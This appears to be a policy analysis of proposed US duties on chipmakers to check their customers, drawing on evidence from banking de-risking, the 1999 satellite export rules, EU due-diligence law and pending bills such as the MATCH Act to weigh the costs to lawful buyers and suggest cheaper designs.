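In June 2014, American authorities fined the French bank BNP Paribas $8.9 billion for violating sanctions on Sudan, Cuba and Iran. The bank had set aside only $1.1 billion. Large banks then cut back the correspondent services they provided to smaller foreign banks. Borchert, De Haas and colleagues (2023), in *Broken Relationships*, studied how this affected exporters in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey between 2011 and 2020.

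The researchers surveyed local banks to learn which had lost a correspondent bank, and mapped those banks' branches. They then compared exporters near an affected branch with similar exporters elsewhere. Exports in the two groups had followed similar trends before the cutbacks. Afterward, exporters near affected branches were less likely to keep exporting, and those that continued sold less abroad. Sales at home made up only part of the loss, and the firms eventually laid off workers.

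These exporters had broken no rules, and most could not solve the problem by changing banks. *Broken Relationships*, a later version of the study by Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues, found that small and medium-sized companies suffered most and that some firms closed.

Chip buyers would probably suffer less than these exporters. Correspondent banking is concentrated, with the five largest American banks holding 92 percent of the country's trade finance claims, while a factory refused by one chip distributor can often try another. BIS has never fined a chipmaker close to $8.9 billion. The danger is greatest for a factory that needs a chip only one company makes, especially if that company has only a handful of distributors.

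Some of the banking evidence supports larger penalties. Borchert and colleagues write that high fines appear to have prevented sanctions violations since the BNP Paribas case, though violations of money-laundering rules have continued. The BNP Paribas fine may therefore have achieved its purpose while harming honest exporters in Turkey and the Balkans.

### When a small customer is no longer worth serving

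Profit explains much of this behavior. U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FACT SHEET* (2023) names profitability as the primary factor in banks' decisions to drop customers. The same reasoning gives the smallest customer that a chip seller would find worth keeping:

*Smallest yearly purchases worth serving = (cost of check + chance of diversion × fine) ÷ profit margin*

Suppose a check costs $500 a year, the margin is 60 percent, and the seller expects a fine whenever a customer diverts chips. The table compares this rule with a duty that penalizes a seller only for failing to make the check.

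| Penalty | Chance that the customer diverts | Smallest yearly purchases worth serving |
|---|---|---|
| Only for skipping the check | Any | $833 |
| $374,474 for diversion | 1 in 1,000 | $1,457 |
| $374,474 for diversion | 1 in 100 | $7,075 |
| $1 million for diversion | 1 in 100 | $17,500 |

In the last case, a seller would do best to drop every customer in the country that buys less than $17,500 a year, even though 99 in 100 of those customers are honest. Real sellers would react less sharply, because BIS rarely catches diversion and ordinarily can't fine a maker that did not know about it. But a law that made chipmakers liable for whatever their distributors' customers did would move chipmakers closer to the case in the bottom row. If the law instead required specific checks, nearly all small customers would still be worth serving.

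### Whether buyers would go elsewhere

American chipmakers worry that customers will prefer suppliers who ask fewer questions. About 70 percent of the US industry's 2024 revenue came from customers abroad, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Advocates for U.S. Trade Policies that Advance American Leadership in Semiconductors*. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* explains that a chipmaker spreads enormous factory and research costs over the chips it sells, so losing customers raises the cost of each chip and leaves less money for research. China bought 31.4 percent of the world's chips in 2022, and American companies supplied 53.4 percent of that market. Multiplying the two puts about 17 percent of world chip sales at stake.

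That figure is an upper limit, since customer checks would not close the Chinese market. American makers would lose barred buyers, honest buyers who could not or would not prove they were eligible, and buyers who left out of annoyance. Nobody has measured the last two groups.

Surveys show that some buyers leave when rules cause long delays. Zheng found that 73 percent of companies had lost sales to Chinese competitors because of license delays, and 55 percent had lost sales to other foreign competitors. These percentages, like the others in that part of the survey, are rounded elevenths, so they probably come from only 11 companies. CSIS found that 54 percent of respondents had lost business because of delays. More than half reported waiting over 180 days on average for a license, far longer than a customer check that takes an afternoon. The results are a good argument against requiring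 more licenses, but a weaker one against requiring customer checks.

Lost sales don't always reduce research. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* found that companies affected by the 2022 controls on China raised research spending by 68 percent, compared with 27 percent at unaffected companies. The AI boom probably explains much of the difference, because Nvidia and other affected companies were selling chips in high demand. Makers of analog chips had no comparable surge in demand.

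Chinese companies already compete in simpler analog chips. In September 2025, China's commerce ministry opened an anti-dumping inquiry into American interface chips and gate drivers, which link parts of a circuit or switch power on and off. The industry group behind the complaint said that imports of these chips from the United States rose 37 percent between 2022 and 2024 while their prices fell 52 percent. The group had reason to choose figures that helped its case, but they suggest that Chinese buyers had alternatives and bought American chips largely on price. Sellers of such chips could therefore lose small sales over even an inexpensive check.

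Switching is harder for precision chips. An engineer who replaces a high-speed signal converter may have to redesign the circuit board, rewrite its software and repeat safety tests. A lawful manufacturer is unlikely to do all this to avoid naming its end user. Russia's drones show the same division. Chinese parts have replaced many more Western parts in the older model than in the newer ones.

Chips that are hard to replace are the best candidates for stricter duties because Russia would have trouble finding substitutes and American makers would lose few honest customers. But honest buyers of these chips would also be the least able to avoid a careless or slow check by buying elsewhere, so the law should set a time limit for reviewing their orders.

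### American satellites after 1999

Critics of export controls often cite the 1999 rules on satellites. Congress feared that American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets, so it moved commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's export rules to the State Department's arms rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). European companies soon advertised "ITAR-free" satellites without American parts.

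The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014) repeats the best-known measure of the damage, from a 2007 government study. The American share of world satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63 percent in 1996–98 to 41 percent in 2002–05, and companies lost an estimated $588 million a year in foreign sales from 2003 to 2006. *The Space Review* reports a steeper fall in the American share of commercial satellites, from 83 to 50 percent.

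Todd Tiahrt, a former congressman who voted for the rules, writes in Townhall that they gave competitors "a reason to build around" American technology, and that Congress risks repeating the mistake with chips. He points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*, questions whether the satellite rules caused the decline. By 2013, with the rules still in force, the American share had risen to 69 percent, higher than before the change. The industry's figures count revenue in the year of launch, often three or more years after the order, so many of the satellites in the 1996–98 figures were ordered under an earlier version of the arms rules. The dot-com crash also hurt American satellite companies in the early 2000s. In 2001, the State Department blamed foreign competition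 and technical faults as well as regulation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*.

The European satellites are also evidence that American parts are hard to replace. State Department investigators discovered that the most profitable "ITAR-free" model had contained American components all along, because some suppliers had neglected to get licenses. Its maker had abandoned the whole line by 2013.

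Hoffner is more convincing about lasting damage, although one good year doesn't prove that the rules did no harm. The estimated losses of $2.35 billion over four years were about 1 percent of the American space industry's revenue but 17 percent of its foreign sales, a serious loss for exporters. The satellite rules are a poor guide to the effects of customer checks, however, because they required arms licenses for lawful exports and effectively closed the Chinese market. A chipmaker that checks its buyers can still sell to everyone who passes.

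### What allied law already requires

If only American companies had to check their buyers, customers could turn to Infineon or STMicroelectronics in Europe, or to Renesas in Japan. But since 2024 the EU has required more of its companies than the United States has, at least for goods that Russia seeks for its weapons.

Since March 2024, EU exporters of high-priority goods and certain other sensitive items have had to ban re-export to Russia in their contracts with most buyers outside the EU. The contracts must provide an adequate remedy for a breach, and exporters must report any breach they learn of to their national authority. The rule exempts sales to partner countries such as the United States, Japan and Britain. Since December 2024, companies selling high-priority goods outside the EU and those partner countries have also had to assess the risk that the goods will reach Russia, document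 the assessment and adopt procedures to reduce the risk. Any foreign companies they control must do the same.

An American duty covering the same chips would therefore remove a difference between the American and EU systems. Texas Instruments and Analog Devices both have European subsidiaries whose exports must already follow the EU rules. Whether those rules have reduced diversion is uncertain. The February 2026 microcontroller attributed to STMicroelectronics in a Russian drone is a reminder that a contract clause doesn't stop a later buyer who never signed it.

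Britain and Japan rely more on bans and licenses. Britain bans direct and indirect exports of such goods to Russia. As of 2025, its guidance urged exporters to make extra checks on high-priority goods, but British law had no equivalent of the EU's compulsory clause. Japan bans listed exports to Russia and to named companies in third countries. In October 2025 it widened its "catch-all" controls, under which exporters need a license for unlisted goods that could be used in conventional weapons.

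Taiwan has the most serious gap because breaking American export law is not itself a crime there. According to Tom's Hardware, Taiwan's own trade law sets prison terms for exporting listed high-tech goods to controlled areas without a permit, but China is a controlled area only for 12 kinds of chipmaking equipment. The economy ministry has promised to amend the law to cover AI chips. Adding analog chips that can be used in radar and missiles would also help, because prosecutors could then charge the export itself without having to find a forged document.

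### The Match and AI Overwatch Acts

Congress is considering a more forceful way to align allies. The Match Act concerns the machines that make chips, which China can't yet build well enough for itself. U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), the text as introduced in April, sets out these steps:

1. Within 60 days of enactment, the Commerce and State departments list the restricted equipment and the Chinese and other facilities to which the controls apply.
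2. They immediately begin talks to persuade allied producers, such as the Netherlands and Japan, to adopt matching controls.
3. After 150 days, with one possible extension of up to 90 days, they certify whether each ally has done so.
4. If talks with an ally have failed, Commerce extends American controls to that country's equipment, even if the equipment has only a trace of American content.

Commerce can lift the extended controls once the ally adopts its own. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the version negotiators have agreed to put in the defense bill would require allied companies to get American permission to service restricted machines in China, work that earlier provisions would have banned.

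ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market for machines that print circuits onto silicon, expects about 20 percent of this year's revenue to come from China. Xinhua's *The Netherlands to do everything in its power to block MATCH Act* (2026) reports that Dutch trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on November 26 that the act's restrictions go "too far" because they cover equipment that can't make AI chips. He also said his government would try to stop the act from taking effect even if Congress passed it. Mediafax's *O lege americană privind exporturile către China provoacă tensiuni cu UE* reports that the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies must agree on controls rather than have them imposed.

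The sponsors have a fair complaint about unequal rules, since an American toolmaker gains nothing by refusing a sale that a Dutch one then makes. But the United States needs allied help to stop diverted chips. European customs officers and prosecutors have to investigate European traders, and BIS ordinarily can't inspect a foreign warehouse without the host government's consent. A quarrel over chipmaking machines could make that help harder to get. Washington could avoid a quarrel over customer checks by adopting duties the EU already has.

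As introduced in the House, the AI Overwatch Act would require Commerce to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain licenses for AI chips, and Congress could block those licenses by joint resolution, according to Kasanmascheff in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. Eastland reports that the act also aims to bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The act would give Chinese buyers another reason to smuggle those chips, which would add work for anyone who has to check where they go.

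Beijing opposes both acts and the Chip Security Act. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that a spokesman for China's Washington embassy warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains. In November, after Commerce restricted AI chips in data centers that serve Chinese companies, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (Global Times, 2026).

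Retaliation could fall on companies that have nothing to do with AI chips. In Zheng's survey, 27 percent of those answering, probably three companies, reported that China had retaliated in their sector over license delays, including in approvals for rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. China's 2025 anti-dumping inquiry threatened makers of analog chips, although in November the White House said China had agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies. The same truce suspended the Affiliates Rule, which shows that Beijing also objects to rules about who owns a customer. A duty that named Russia and applied equally in every transit country would probably provoke less retaliation.

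### Designs that would cost less

Congress or BIS could write a duty in several ways that would spare lawful customers.

| Design | Who would benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Heavier checks only for chips found in weapons | Buyers of ordinary chips | Russia can redesign around them |
| Checks above a yearly quantity | Students, repair shops and small factories | Traders can split orders |
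| Legal protection for makers that complete set checks | Honest buyers in transit countries | Makers may do the minimum |
| Shared screening data | Small chipmakers | One error can cut a buyer off from every supplier |

Scaling duties to military value would work better by model number than by customs code, since one code covers every amplifier. Even if each of the 2,797 foreign components in the Ukrainian agency's count were a different Texas Instruments model, they would make up about 3.5 percent of the roughly 80,000 products the company sells. BIS would have to update the list of models as new wreckage came in, and could add close substitutes for each chip so that Russia couldn't order a similar model instead.

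BIS could adapt a test from the Match Act, which covers equipment only if China and other countries of concern can't make it at comparable quality and in enough volume to meet 75 percent of their own demand. The Semiconductor Industry Association similarly argues that governments should not control most goods that buyers can get from foreign suppliers. If BIS applied the test to chips, the strictest checks would cover parts that Russia can't readily buy from a Chinese maker. Less burdensome duties, such as answering trace requests, could still apply to all chips.

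A quantity threshold should count a customer's purchases over a year. If makers had to identify the end user whenever a customer bought more than 1,000 units of a listed chip in a year, a student buying five would notice no change. A factory building 1,000 drones a month, with one such chip in each, would need 12,000 a year and exceed the limit. Traders could stay within it by splitting their purchases among 12 companies, but they would have to create and maintain all 12, and a shared address or bank account could expose the group.

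A legal safe harbor would protect a chipmaker from penalties if it made the required checks honestly but a customer deceived it. This would remove most of the incentive to abandon small buyers in Kazakhstan or Turkey. Like the proposed presumption for sales to validated distributors, the protection should depend on the maker's own checks and end if the maker ignored a clear warning.

Shared screening would let small chipmakers use a common database instead of each buying its own, and would make orders split among suppliers easier to spot. American banks already have legal protection when they share information with each other about suspected money laundering. Competing chipmakers would need a neutral operator to run the database, so that Analog Devices could learn that a customer was suspicious without seeing what that customer bought from Texas Instruments.

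The operator would also need to tell a buyer why it had been flagged and correct mistakes quickly. Now, a Turkish factory that one distributor wrongly refuses can go to another, but a wrong entry in a common database could lead every distributor to refuse it. A deadline of, say, ten working days for reviewing a complaint would limit the harm, and a small government fee on large orders of listed chips could pay for the reviewers.
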